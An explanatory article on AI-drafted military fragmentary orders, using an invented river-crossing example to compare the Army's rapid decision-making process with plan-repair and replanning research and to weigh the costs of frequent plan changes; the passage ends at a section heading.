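# AI-written fragmentary orders: revising military plans under time pressure

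## What a fragmentary order is and how a plan is changed during an operation

A fragmentary order (FRAGORD, formerly FRAGO) is a military order that states only what changes in an order already in force. Headquarters issue them during an operation, when events have made part of the plan unworkable and there is no time to rewrite the whole plan. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a paper on how US Army divisions plan in large-scale combat operations, Harrell (2026) describes headquarters that turn their approved plans into fragmentary orders daily.

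Software can now propose a changed plan in seconds and draft the order that communicates it. The draft is usually written by a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. By repeating this prediction, it can summarise reports and write documents in a required format, but the method does not guarantee that what it writes is true or workable. Most of what a staff does between noticing a problem and issuing the order is not writing, and the value of the software's speed depends on what that work involves.

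### The three orders

A warning order (WARNORD) gives notice that an order or a change is coming, so units can begin to fuel, pack and move before they know the details. The operation order (OPORD) is the full order, and the fragmentary order amends it. Civil Air Patrol, the civilian auxiliary of the US Air Force, teaches its volunteers the same three types of order and describes the fragmentary order as a way to modify the original "without a complete rewrite".

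An operation order has five paragraphs:

1. Situation: the enemy, the ground, and friendly forces nearby.
2. Mission: who is to do what, when, where and why.
3. Execution: the commander's intent, the concept of the operation, and the tasks of each unit.
4. Sustainment (older texts have "service support"): fuel, ammunition, medical care, transport.
5. Command and signal: who is in charge, where, and how to reach them.

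The commander's intent briefly states the purpose of the operation and the result wanted. The concept of the operation outlines how the force will achieve that result. According to a U.S. Marine Corps training text, forces across the United States and NATO use the five-paragraph format for orders, and a short, easily understood order is better than a long, complicated one.

A fragmentary order keeps this structure. The Army's task standard for issuing one, which the University of Toledo reproduces, allows it to be oral or written and limits it to the parts of the original order that have changed, in their original sequence. The version on Army Study Guide, a site for soldiers preparing for promotion boards, also requires all five paragraph headings, with "No change" under any heading where nothing has changed.

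A reader takes the words "no change" to mean that someone checked the paragraph and found that it still holds. A fragmentary order makes no sense alone, so its reader also needs the operation order and every earlier amendment. After a week of daily changes, the order in force may not exist as a single text anywhere.

### A river crossing at 0400

In an invented example, a division has orders to cross a river at 0400 and seize a road junction on the far side before the enemy's reserve arrives, which the staff expects at about 1000. The 1st and 2nd Brigades will cross at the same time, the 1st at a site called North and the 2nd at a site called South. The 3rd Brigade waits in reserve. The plan has twelve timed tasks.

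| | Time | Task | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0300 | Drones search the far bank at both sites | Division |
| 2 | 0315 | 1st Brigade moves to North | Division |
| 3 | 0315 | 2nd Brigade moves to South | Division |
| 4 | 0340–0400 | Artillery fires on the far bank at both sites | Division |
| 5 | 0345–0600 | Fighters cover the crossing | Air headquarters |
| 6 | 0350–0420 | Jamming of enemy radios and drone links | Corps |
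| 7 | 0352–0400 | Imaging satellite passes over the enemy reserve | Nobody, in the time left |
| 8 | 0400 | Cyber action against the enemy's command network | Joint command, which has authorised it for 0400 only |
| 9 | 0400 | 1st Brigade's assault boats cross at North | Division |
| 10 | 0400 | 2nd Brigade's assault boats cross at South | Division |
| 11 | 0430 | Engineers start a floating bridge at each site | Division |
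| 12 | 0530 | Tanks of both brigades cross, each at its own site | Division |

At 0200 enemy artillery hits South, destroying the boats and cratering the approach road. The engineers report that they cannot reopen the site before daylight. The 2nd Brigade is still in its assembly area, unhurt, but has nowhere to cross.

### Two ways of planning

The division used the military decision-making process (MDMP), the Army's method for deliberate planning, to produce the original order. The process has seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval, and production of the order. A COA is a proposed way to carry out a mission. In the full process, the staff develops several COAs, war-games each against likely enemy moves, compares them on criteria set beforehand, and recommends one to the commander. Kuczynski (2023),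 in *Military Decision-Making Process*, compares the MDMP to a crew-served weapon that takes time and training to master. Harrell allows about two days for a properly manned planning cell to complete it.

A planning process that takes two days is too slow for changing a plan in the middle of an operation. Ike's *Bridging the Chasm* recounts that critics were already complaining between 1997 and 2001 that the process produced decisions too slowly. In revisions between 2005 and 2012, the Army added a quicker method to its doctrine, the rapid decision-making and synchronization process (RDSP). According to the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), the longer process looks for the best possible answer, while the RDSP looks for one that works and arrives in time, provided it fits the mission, the existing concept and what the commander intends. The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making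 and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, an extract from a staff handbook, shows that leaders save time by skipping the decision criteria and the formal comparison of options, and relying on experience and intuition to reach one acceptable answer. They can do this because the method starts from an existing order, for which much of the thinking has already been done.

The method has been stable. The closing steps in the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) match those of the 2020 guide almost word for word. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced that chapter. Harrell, writing after another edition came out in November 2024, still describes the process as a technique for working from an existing order. The process has five steps.

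**Officers compare the situation with the order.** They watch for variances, which are differences between what the order assumed and what is happening. The U.S. Army guide has two pages of example indicators, including success or failure in crossing a gap (a river, ditch or similar obstacle). The report from South is an obvious variance, but others on the list, such as a shortage in one class of supply, are easier to overlook.

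To determine what decision is needed, the chief of operations and a few section heads ask whether the variance from the plan offers an opportunity or threatens the main effort, and whether they can deal with it within the existing concept of operations.

**Develop a course of action.** They screen ideas against the mission, the commander's intent, where units are now and how freely they can move, and limits such as supply. The commander is as likely as anyone else to outline the course of action. At the river, the obvious options are to send the 2nd Brigade across at North behind the 1st, postpone everything until a second site is ready, or cross with one brigade and hold the other back.

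The staff refines and validates the idea by checking that it is feasible, suitable and acceptable, normally through a mental war game. Each staff section considers whether the change works in its own field, what else would have to change, and how the enemy might respond. If the idea fails these checks, the staff modifies it or develops another.

**Implement.** The headquarters issues a fragmentary order or, in exceptional cases, a new operation order. Commanders in a hurry often give the order by voice first, and headquarters at battalion level and above then confirm it with a written fragmentary order. If time permits, leaders have subordinates explain their critical tasks back to them.

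The fourth step is the one most at risk when time is short. Harrell's evidence concerns the slower process but suggests a similar problem. Observers at most division exercises see staffs skip course of action analysis, so a rough concept goes straight to publication and units fight from products that lack the detail to synchronise them. Harrell also reports that sections often drop files into a shared folder, where one planner compiles them, fills in some blanks and publishes the order. Harrell writes, "This does not work", and recommends that a senior officer read the order before it goes out. A program that compiles files and fills in blanks faster would speed up work that staffs already do too carelessly, so a more useful program would help with the war game, which they often skip.

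### Who may approve a change

In Army doctrine, changes to a plan are either execution decisions or adjustment decisions. An execution decision stays within the existing concept of the operation, such as changing a unit's route or moving a reserve at a moment anticipated in the plan. An adjustment decision changes the concept, but the new option must still conform to the commander's intent. Under the U.S. Army guide, commanders may delegate execution decisions to their deputies, chiefs of staff, executive officers or operations officers, but they normally make adjustment decisions themselves.

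Losing the South site calls for an adjustment decision, so someone has to wake the commander. The concept was for two brigades to cross abreast at two sites, and any workable plan now puts one behind the other or leaves one out. If the division had planned three sites with one to spare, the same shellfire would probably have led to an execution decision, which the operations officer could have made in five minutes. The guide's test is whether the concept changes substantially, but people have to judge that in a hurry, and they have an incentive to avoid disturbing the commander.

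Approving a change also differs from releasing the order that carries it. Release authority is the power to issue an order in the commander's name. In a division, each fragmentary order carries the name of the operations officer, the G-3, and Harrell gives this as the reason that officer should review and enforce it. A commander who delegates authority stays personally responsible for all decisions, including those a deputy makes, though what this means in law is a separate matter.

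Staffs find the division of labour hard in practice. *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (Center for Army Lessons Learned, 2025) describes what observers reported across four large exercises in fiscal year 2024. Responsibilities were unclear between planning cells, and branch plans, the alternatives a staff prepares for foreseeable trouble, were under-developed. A branch plan for the loss of one site would have given the staff a prepared response to the 0200 crisis.

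### One-third of the time

The longer a division spends planning, the less time its brigades have to prepare. The Lightning Press lists this as a drawback of the full planning process. To limit it, the Army has a rule of thumb that a headquarters uses no more than one-third of the available time and leaves two-thirds to its subordinates. Some units prefer one-fifth and four-fifths, according to an Army officer-course lesson hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

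In *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, Perez (2025) works through the case of a mechanised infantry company three hours from its start time, which leaves its captain one hour to finish a plan. Perez also notes that Army schools allow four to eight hours for planning, while a junior leader in the field may get one or two hours after a fragmentary order arrives, short of sleep and unsure where the enemy is.

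Each headquarters applies the rule in turn, so the remaining time shrinks geometrically. If T minutes remain and n headquarters each take a third of what reaches them, the next level down gets T × (2/3)ⁿ. At 0200 the division has 120 minutes before the crossing. It takes 40 and issues its order at 0240, leaving 80. The brigade then takes 27, the battalion 18 and the company 12, which leaves about 24 minutes for the platoon that has to get into the boats.

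If software cuts the division's share from 40 minutes to five, and each level below still takes a full third of the time it has left, the platoon gets 34 minutes. That is only ten more than before, because the headquarters in between use the other 25 minutes the division saved. The platoon would gain all 35 only if those headquarters took no longer than before or had faster tools of their own.

A warning order gives subordinate units more time to prepare. If the division radios at 0210 that South is closed and the 2nd Brigade should stand fast and expect to use North, the brigade can look at roads and recall its advance parties half an hour before the written order comes.

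### Why the domains are hard to change together

The crossing is a multi-domain operation, one that combines actions on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, although this one needs no ships. The U.S. Army's *Operations* (2022) notes that a commander may need capabilities that outside organisations provide, and that their effects may depend on conditions in other domains. The table shows the staff's options at 0200. The division can alter eight of its twelve tasks on its own authority, but the other four depend on outside organisations' schedules.

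Air support runs on the air tasking order, a schedule that assigns aircraft to missions for a given day. Harrell wants a division to submit its requests for effects 72 to 96 hours before execution, so the fighters over the river at 0345 were requested three or four days earlier. An air headquarters can divert aircraft at short notice, but it generally has to take them from someone else.

Some measures keep friendly forces from killing one another. Airspace coordinating measures are routes and blocks of air that keep aircraft, drones and shells apart. Fire support coordination measures are lines and areas on the map that govern who may fire where, and with whose consent. The U.S. Army guide lists modifying either kind among the things a new course of action may require. It also lists both among the variances that may force a new decision. A change that fixes one unit's plan can therefore create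 a problem for a neighbouring unit.

Satellite passes are even harder to reschedule. A low-flying imaging satellite circles the earth in roughly an hour and a half and is in view of any one place for only a few minutes. Because the earth turns beneath it, the next useful pass may be many hours away. The time of the cyber action is fixed by its authorisation, since approval for 0400 does not cover 0500. Attacks on networks usually need approval from well above a division, partly because a way into a network may work only once and partly because the effects can spread.

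A U.S. Army article on the daily cycle of large headquarters places such capabilities "almost exclusively at the joint level" and describes units synchronising them through targeting, the process that matches weapons and other effects to enemy targets. An article in Small Wars Journal criticises that process as "unresponsive" and "inflexible" in division and corps exercises.

Postponing the crossing by an hour would do more harm to the plan than any other available change, even though it would alter only one number in the mission paragraph. By the time the first boat touched the water, the jamming would have ended, the satellite would be gone, the cyber authorisation would have expired and more than half of the air cover would have been used up.

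### The order the staff might write

So the commander keeps 0400 and gives up South. The staff issues this at 0240:

> **FRAGORD 7 to OPORD 3**
>
> **1. Situation.** Enemy artillery closed SOUTH at 0200. Do not expect SOUTH to reopen before daylight. Otherwise no change.
>
> **2. Mission.** No change.
>
> **3. Execution.**
> Commander's intent: No change.
> Concept: The division crosses at NORTH only, 1st Brigade leading, 2nd Brigade following.
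> 1st Brigade: Cross at 0400 as planned. Control all traffic at NORTH. Hand over assault boats to 2nd Brigade at 0500.
> 2nd Brigade: Stay in assembly area until 0415, then move to NORTH. Cross from 0500. Tanks follow 1st Brigade's tanks from 0700.
> 3rd Brigade: No change.
> Engineers: Send the SOUTH bridging company to NORTH by 0430. Build one bridge.
> Artillery: No change. Fire at both sites.
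> Coordinating instructions: No change to jamming, satellite pass or cyber action. Jamming ends at 0420, before 2nd Brigade crosses. Division has requested air cover until 0800. Until this is confirmed, plan on air cover ending at 0600.
>
> **4. Sustainment.** Move the SOUTH casualty collection point to NORTH. Otherwise no change.
>
> **5. Command and signal.** No change. Acknowledge.

Four of the twelve tasks change (3, 10, 11 and 12) and eight stay the same. Counting unchanged tasks is a simple way to measure plan stability, the share of an old plan that is kept in the new one. Some tasks are kept deliberately. For example, the guns still fire at South because shelling the far bank there may keep enemy troops opposite a crossing that will not happen.

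The coordinating instructions show the problems the change creates. The 2nd Brigade will cross after the jamming stops, and its tanks will cross without fighters overhead unless the air headquarters agrees to keep them there longer. "No change" is accurate for the jamming because its times are the same, but the jamming no longer protects the brigade. A staff can discover this only by comparing the new crossing times with the old jamming window.

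## Repairing a plan or replacing it: the theory

FRAGORD 7 keeps eight of the original plan's twelve tasks. Staffs keep old tasks partly because working out new ones takes effort, and a program that produces a whole plan in seconds removes that reason. The division at the river could have had a new plan at 0201, another at 0231 when new drone reports arrived, and more until the boats entered the water. Military writers disagree about whether that would help. Computer scientists who study planning have worked on a narrower version of the question since the 1990s and have measured some of the drawbacks.

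### The case for tempo

The argument for changing plans quickly usually starts from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeating loop. In this "OODA loop", each side observes what is happening, orients itself (makes sense of what it has seen), decides and acts. Suppose one side completes the loop in ten minutes and the other in thirty. By the time the slower side acts, the faster side has changed the situation two or three times, so the slower side carries out a plan for circumstances that no longer exist and has to start again, further behind. On this view, the faster side's decisions only have to be adequate, as long as each one comes before the opponent has dealt with the last.

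Defence institutes have restated the argument for AI. Annett (2026), of the US National Defense University, argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that events across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace already move too fast for unaided human thought, so advantage shifts to whoever can act coherently across all of these domains at computational speed. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2* adds that when people run the middle of the loop, an assessment may be out of date before anyone carries out the decision based on it. Lacdan (2026), in *LANPAC 2026*, reports a similar view among US Army leaders, who told a symposium in Honolulu that decision speed is one of the keys to multi-domain dominance in the Pacific.

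Scale AI, which sells such systems to the US military, makes the boldest version of this argument. *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) compares the advantage of faster decisions to playing chess with three moves for each one the opponent makes, and calls speed to decision "a weapons system of its own". The company wants planning software to run many simulations and give commanders courses of action that fit the current battlefield, replacing a planning cycle that takes months and produces binders of fixed options.

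The chess comparison leaves out the time it takes to move. A chess piece moves instantly, but a brigade has to receive the order, work out what it means, tell its battalions and drive there. The paper's historical example, Britain's air defence in 1940, is closer to chess than most military operations because the headquarters was directing fighters that could take off within minutes. The modern example is Ukraine, but the paper uses it to describe how fast a country fields new technology, and says the result has been an almost frozen front.

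Boyd's loop ends with an action, so it includes the time units take to respond. If a headquarters decides in one minute and its units take two hours to respond, the loop takes two hours and one minute. Advocates of tempo are right that delay is harmful. If a division takes a road junction before the enemy's reserve arrives, for example, the enemy's plan for that reserve is worthless. But they still have to show that a faster decision at headquarters shortens the whole loop.

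### The mission-command reply

Mission command is the practice of giving subordinates a purpose and letting them decide how to achieve it. The US Army's definition, as War on the Rocks gives it, includes mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, argue that uncritical use of AI in command would undermine these. Staff officers come to understand a problem and feel responsible for it by working through it. If they receive a finished answer instead, they may not, and will then struggle to explain the plan to the units below or notice when it is failing. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to stop using the AI whenever it starts to erode their own grasp of the plan. Their article is mainly philosophical, and they call the evidence from its two illustrative wargames anecdotal.

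*Shared Understanding at Machine Speed*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, describes shared understanding as, in part, the ability to "anticipate actions without continuous direction". It warns that armies which speed up their existing processes without shared understanding will get "tempo without coherence". This suggests that units need fewer orders when they can anticipate what their neighbours and their commander will do, although Wilcox and Metcalf do not say so. A brigade that acts on its own judgement also does not have to wait for division. Mission command can therefore shorten Boyd's loop by having lower-level units make the decisions.

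AI could serve that approach too. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want software to condense reports going up the chain and distil concise guidance for the people at the bottom. But this could also go wrong, because more data does not necessarily give a commander more understanding. The Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat* criticises new command tools for leaving the hardest parts of the loop, orienting and deciding, to the company commander, whom it calls "the single most constrained node in the formation".

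At the river, initiative would solve part of the problem. If the commander of the 2nd Brigade hears that South is gone and knows that the division wants the junction before 1000, the commander needs no permission to keep the brigade in its assembly area, recall the advance parties and study the roads to North. But the brigade cannot take over North, because the 1st Brigade is using it, and it cannot extend the jamming, which belongs to corps. Wilcox and Metcalf raise this difficulty themselves when they ask what happens if an initiative needs resources from the reserve or a neighbouring unit. That will happen often in a multi-domain operation. Someone above both brigades has to decide who gets the crossing site and inform the rest of the division through a fragmentary order.

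Both sides, then, need fragmentary orders. They disagree about how much of the plan each order should change and how often a new one should arrive, and planning researchers have addressed both questions.

### What it means to repair a plan

In AI planning research, a plan is a collection of actions, each with preconditions (what must be true before it can start) and effects (what it makes true). The plan works if every action's preconditions hold when it starts and the goal holds at the end. The preconditions for Task 10, in which the 2nd Brigade's assault boats cross at South, are boats, a brigade on the bank and a usable site. The shelling at 0200 left the task without boats or a usable site.

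Plan replacement, which researchers usually call replanning, ignores the old plan and works from the new situation and the goal. Plan repair starts from the old plan and changes only as much as is needed to make it work again. *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) describes SHOPFIXER, a repair program for plans arranged as a tree, with the mission at the top, large tasks below it and single actions at the bottom. The program records which earlier action supplied each precondition. When something goes wrong, it uses this record to find the earliest task that has lost a precondition, then replans the larger task one level up. It moves further up the tree only if that branch has no solution. Here it would begin with "2nd Brigade crosses at South", find no solution, and move up to "2nd Brigade crosses", where North becomes an option.

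Repairing a plan is not guaranteed to take less work than replacing it. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) recounts a proof by Nebel and Koehler that reusing a plan is no easier in the worst case than planning from scratch, and that conservative changes can be strictly harder to find.

Plan repair also has no single definition. In *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025) compared SHOPFIXER with two other programs for tree-shaped plans, REWRITE and IPyHOPPER, and proved that each uses a different definition of repair. REWRITE requires only that the new plan begin with exactly the actions the agent has already carried out, and can change everything after that. SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER try to confine their changes to a small part of the tree.

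The three algorithms also treat half-finished tasks differently. If a unit has done two steps of a three-step task when the third becomes impossible, SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER will consider restarting the task by another method. REWRITE rejects the result unless an approved method produces the whole sequence of steps, including the two already done. Interrupted tasks are normal in war, so an army buying "plan repair" software would want to know how it handles them. REWRITE was often the slowest because it rebuilds so much. SHOPFIXER's records saved time on larger problems, while the simpler IPyHOPPER was sometimes fastest on small ones. Zaidins and colleagues mention military operations as a use, but they tested the algorithms on three standard puzzles from planning competitions.

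### How much of the old plan survives

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, introduced the usual way to measure how far a new plan departs from an old one. If P is the old plan and Q the new one, the distance between them is

D(P,Q) = |P \ Q| + |Q \ P|

Here P \ Q means the actions in P that are missing from Q, Q \ P means the actions in Q that were not in P, and the bars mean the number of actions in each set. A smaller distance means a more stable plan, and two identical plans have a distance of zero. An action that moves to a new time or place counts twice, once as a removal and once as an addition.

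In one study, researchers built a repair program on an existing planner called LPG and compared it with replanning from scratch. Repair produced more stable plans, and could produce them more efficiently. Tewari quotes figures from one set of runs, on a timed puzzle about drivers and lorries, in which repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the original plan and replanning changed 66.0%. In some cases replanning kept as little as 15–20% of the old plan. The advantage of repair grew with the size of the problem.

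The first-step figure matters most for an army, because the first step is what people are about to do or have already begun. The disturbance did not require changing two-thirds of that step. The replanner found a different good answer because its instructions gave no weight to the old one. Goldman and colleagues confirmed the general result on more than 700 problems in three domains and extended it to disturbances during execution. They also write that radical changes after trivial disturbances confuse users, which is plausible, though their experiments measured only programs.

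A planner can also look for the most stable plan directly by changing how plans are scored. Keeping an old action carries no penalty, while adding a new action or leaving out an old one carries a penalty of 1. Any program that finds the plan with the lowest total penalty will then find the one closest to the original.

That guarantee is only as good as the goal the program receives, as the river crossing shows. FRAGORD 7 changes four tasks, so its distance from the original plan is 8 (a repair that changed only three would score 6). If the division instead left the 2nd Brigade behind, tasks 3 and 10, its move and its boat crossing, would disappear, adding 1 each. The bridging and the tank crossing would still have to change, adding 2 each, for a total of 6. If the program's only goals are to seize the junction and keep the distance small, it will rank this plan above FRAGORD 7, even though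 the plan leaves half of the assault force on the wrong bank.

A planner that instead ignores the old plan and writes a replacement finds a usable site called West, a few kilometres from North, and has both brigades cross abreast at 0500. All eight of the division's own tasks change, and so does the air cover, if the air headquarters agrees to move it. With nine tasks changed, the new plan is at a distance of 18 from the old one. The jamming, the satellite pass and the cyber action keep their old times and come too early to help, as they would if the division only postponed the crossing.

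| Plan | Old tasks kept | Distance | Who crosses during the jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave 2nd Brigade behind | 8 | 6 | 1st Brigade |
| FRAGORD 7 | 8 | 8 | 1st Brigade |
| North and West at 0500 | 3 | 18 | Nobody |

The replacement scores higher for keeping three old tasks, although all three are now useless to it. The measure counts every old action that is still in the plan, whether or not the action still does anything.

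### Keeping commitments

Some researchers concluded that a planner should care about an old plan mainly because other people have relied on it, and that similarity was the wrong thing to measure. Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, point out that the distance measure ignores order, so a plan to do A and then B has zero distance from a plan to do B and then A. They propose recording what others depend on and penalizing the new plan for each dependency it breaks. In their example, one planetary rover relies on a second to collect its results and send them back to base. The second rover may change its route freely but should still collect the data.

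In *The Metrics Matter!*, Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014) tested three replanning goals (computing speed, similarity to the old plan and keeping commitments) in a common planning framework and found that none was a good substitute for another. A plan close to the old one may therefore still break many of its commitments. They still see reasons to want similarity, because a planner has to communicate changes to others, explain them to supervisors and check them again where its model of the world is incomplete. A division staff has to do all of this each time it amends an order.

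In *Plan Commitment*, Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023) deal with the harder case in which agents communicate little and keep their goals private, so no list of dependencies exists. Their repair program tries to keep using the resources the original plan had booked, on the theory that other agents have planned around them. They found that two plans equally distant from the original can disrupt other agents to quite different degrees. Their program caused fewer failures among the other agents than replanning or ordinary stability repair.

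This is close to the division's position, since the air headquarters, corps and the joint command each run their own schedules and know little about the division's. It also explains why the words "no change" in FRAGORD 7 were a problem. The jamming itself stayed the same, but the 2nd Brigade could no longer rely on it. Talamadupula and colleagues write commitments as conditions to be met, such as "jamming is on while boats are in the water". Checking that condition would have caught the problem at once, whereas software that reported only a stability score would have missed it.

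Writing the conditions down takes a lot of work, and an operation order does not contain them in that form. The order gives the time of the jamming, but the reader must infer whom the jamming is meant to protect.

### When to start again

Tewari has tried to turn all this into a rule. The paper is pure theory from an author at an investment firm, and its tests check the mathematics, not the behaviour of any real staff, but it makes the trade-off explicit. Repair is at least as good as replacement when

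σ × (D_replace − D_repair) ≥ Δ + c_repair − c_replace

where σ is the cost to everyone else of one unit of plan distance, Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best fresh one, and the two c's are the costs of working the plans out. When software makes both kinds of planning nearly free, the c's vanish. If σ is also zero, then apart from damage that costs nothing to patch, the best policy is to replan at every disturbance. So with free planning the only reason left to keep an old plan is that other people depend on it.

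In the river example, the last tanks start to cross at 0700 under FRAGORD 7 and at 0630 under the replacement, so Δ is 30 minutes. The repair has a distance of 8 and the replacement 18, a difference of 10. Repair is therefore the right choice if each unit of distance harms the division at least as much as three minutes of delay. The replacement requires new fire plans and newly cleared routes, and it loses the jamming, so the harm per unit looks well above that threshold and repair is clearly better. The weak point is σ, which someone has to estimate. Using a single value for every change is also crude, because it treats moving a casualty collection point as equal to missing a cyber window.

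The rule also depends on how far the damage spreads. Tewari counts the broken actions plus everything downstream that relied on them. The loss of South breaks four tasks, the 2nd Brigade's move there, the boat crossing, the bridging and the tank crossing, and FRAGORD 7 changes all four. The spread depends on how the plan's tasks are linked. In a plan of twelve tasks where each depends on the one before, a random failure affects 6.5 tasks on average. In a plan made of two independent chains of six, it affects 3.5. The original plan, with its two crossing sites, was more like the two chains. FRAGORD 7 puts one brigade behind the other, sharing boats and a bridge, so the repaired plan is more fragile than the original, and neither brigade's tanks can cross if the bridge at North breaks.

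Replacing a plan becomes the better choice as the damage to it increases, and experimental evidence from travel planning gives this some support. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cancelled flights, hotels and attractions in finished itineraries and compared several ways of fixing them.

| | Full replanning (best model) | Repair (IPyHOPPER) |
|---|---|---|
| One disruption: success | 97.0% | 96.8% |
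| One disruption: edits, share of plan kept | 6.6, 65% | 1.0, 93% |
| Several at once: success | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Several at once: edits, share of plan kept | 9.1, 57% | 2.2, 87% |

With a single cancellation, replanning achieved no more than repair and changed far more of the trip. With several cancellations at once, replanning succeeded more often than repair, although replanners using two other language models did worse. Repair typically took 2.3 seconds on the harder cases, but in 12 of 200 it reached its five-minute limit without producing a plan. Because of these timeouts, a staff using repair would want a replanner running alongside it.

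Repair does not always preserve much more of the old plan, either. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026), another study of travel plans, compared a planner that started from the old itinerary with one that started from scratch. After an attraction closed, the first kept 81% of the itinerary and the second kept 35%. In a different test, where even the most stable good plan kept only 70%, they kept 68% and 67%.

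The division would have the clearest case for replacing its plan if it lost North as well, because neither brigade would then have anywhere to cross. Replacement would also be right if the enemy's reserve were now due at 0630, because FRAGORD 7 does not put the 2nd Brigade's tanks across until after 0700 and no small change would fix that. If the staff does not know whether North is still usable, a drone flight to find out is worth a few minutes, since the answer decides between repair and replacement. If it already knows that both sites are gone, further diagnosis has no value in Tewari's model, and the staff should get on with the new plan. Talamadupula and colleagues give urgency as another reason to replace a plan. In their example, a rover with a rock in front of it should make a new path at once and not try to salvage the old one.

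These models count a predictable plan as a benefit to everyone who relies on it. In war, unlike in travel planning, the enemy may also be relying on it. If the drones find anti-tank teams dug in behind North, the most stable repair sends both assault brigades into them. A planner that scores stability without modelling an opponent would rate that plan highly.

### What a minute saved at the top is worth

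At 0200, 120 minutes remain. If the division, brigade and battalion in turn each use a full third of the remaining time, a company gets 120 × (2/3)³, or about 36 minutes. If software cuts the division's share from 40 minutes to one, the company gets 119 × (2/3)², or about 53 minutes. The extra 17 minutes would be a real help to people who have to brief a platoon in the dark and get it to the water.

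That assumes the division sends one order. Suppose a drone report at 0230 leads the program to produce a different plan, which the division sends at 0231. The brigade, still nine minutes from finishing its own order, discards its work and starts again with 89 minutes left. The company ends up with 40 minutes. If the division sends a new plan every half hour, each order replaces the previous one before battalion has passed it on. The company receives no order until 0347, when it has 13 minutes left.

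| What the division does | Last order leaves division | Time the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| One order, planned by hand | 0240 | 36 minutes |
| One order, planned by software | 0201 | 53 minutes |
| Software order, replaced once | 0231 | 40 minutes |
| New software order every half hour | 0331 | 13 minutes |

The time the company has depends on when the division sends its last order. If a replacement goes out after 0240, the company has less time than if a slow staff had sent a single order.

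The comparison is not entirely fair to the software, because a slow staff has to deal with new events too. The slow staff can easily add news that arrives at 0230 to its 0240 order, since it has not yet issued anything. But if something essential happens at 0245, the slow staff needs another 25 minutes, and the company gets 22 minutes instead of the 33 it would get with software. Speed helps when the second change is necessary, but it does harm when the division sends changes just because they are easy to produce, and a slower staff would have ignored them or combined them into one order.

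The table is also based on the assumption that every new order makes the brigade start from nothing. That is true when the order replaces the plan, but much less so when it repairs it. If the 0231 order had altered only the 2nd Brigade's route, the 1st Brigade could have carried on, and the 2nd could have kept most of its work. A force can change its plan often without losing too much work only if the changes are small.

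Changing the plan also costs time for units that have already moved. Under FRAGORD 7, the 2nd Brigade leaves its assembly area at 0415. If an order at 0430 turns it around because South has reopened, it will have lost thirty minutes by the time it returns to its starting point, plus the time needed to turn several hundred vehicles around on a country road at night. If another order then sends it north again, the brigade will have driven for an hour without making a crossing, even if each order was the best available when the division sent it.

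### Changing the plan too often

Production planners also face this problem, and they call a schedule "nervous" when small changes in what the factory has to deliver cause large and repeated changes in the orders for parts. For example, a customer moves a delivery by two days, the factory reschedules its assembly line for the week, and a supplier three steps up the supply chain gets a cancellation followed by a rush order. One common remedy is to freeze the schedule for the near future, so that new information can change next month's work but not tomorrow's.

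Another approach is match-up scheduling, which Tewari describes as rescheduling after a disruption so as to rejoin the original schedule later. Tewari cites proofs of the conditions under which this is optimal. Similarly, in FRAGORD 7 the two brigades cross in a different order than planned, but once both are across, the rest of the operation can go ahead as written. Once planners choose the point where the old plan resumes, every unit whose work falls after that point also knows it can ignore the change.

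The part of this that applies best to armies is how changes grow as they pass down through levels that depend on one another. Freezing applies less well because an enemy, unlike a factory's customers, can study the frozen period and attack during it. A division that refused all changes in the last hour before a crossing would have to send boats to a bank even if it knew the bank was mined. It might instead raise the threshold for changes as the crossing approaches, so that a moderate improvement justifies a new order at 0215 but only the prospect of disaster does at 0345.

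Tewari's model of repeated disruptions leads to a similar rule. When every change carries a fixed penalty, the best policy is to tolerate mismatches between the plan and reality until they pass a threshold. In a division the penalty is considerable, because even an order that changes one line has to pass through every headquarters, and each has to read it, compare it with the plan and acknowledge it. In 22 of the 25 simulated cases, the range of tolerable mismatch was wider when disruptions were more frequent, probably because a repair is worth less if something else will soon break it. Advocates of tempo draw the opposite lesson from a fast-moving battle, but the two views can be reconciled if the program revises its plan continuously inside the headquarters and the division releases a new order only when the mismatch is large enough to justify the disruption that order would cause.

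Each small repair to a plan makes the next one harder, until rebuilding the plan takes less work than repairing it again. The model's term for this is patch debt. The division is now on its seventh amendment to OPORD 3. Fast software could help by merging the amendments into one clean order during a quiet hour, without changing anyone's task. Neither side of the tempo argument has much reason to oppose this.

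## How the software drafts a revised order, and how it does in simulation

A program that turns the 0200 report from South into FRAGORD 7 has seven jobs. One language model can attempt all seven in a single reply, but most published designs divide the work. Language models read and write well, while ordinary programs are better at calculating times, distances and sums.

| Step | What usually does the work | Result at the river |
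|---|---|---|
| Detect that events depart from the plan | A rule | Task 10 has lost its boats and its site |
| Update the picture of forces | A language model reads reports, and rules file the results | South closed until daylight, 2nd Brigade unhurt |
| Generate options | A language model or a search program | Follow the 1st Brigade at North, postpone, or leave the 2nd Brigade behind |
| Check them against constraints | Rules, an optimisation program or a simulation | Postponing loses the jamming, the satellite and the cyber action |
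| Choose | A person, from a list that a program has ranked | Cross at North only |
| Draft the text | A language model or a template | FRAGORD 7 |
| Send tasks to units or machines | A rule | New tasks for both brigades and the engineers |

### From the report to the order

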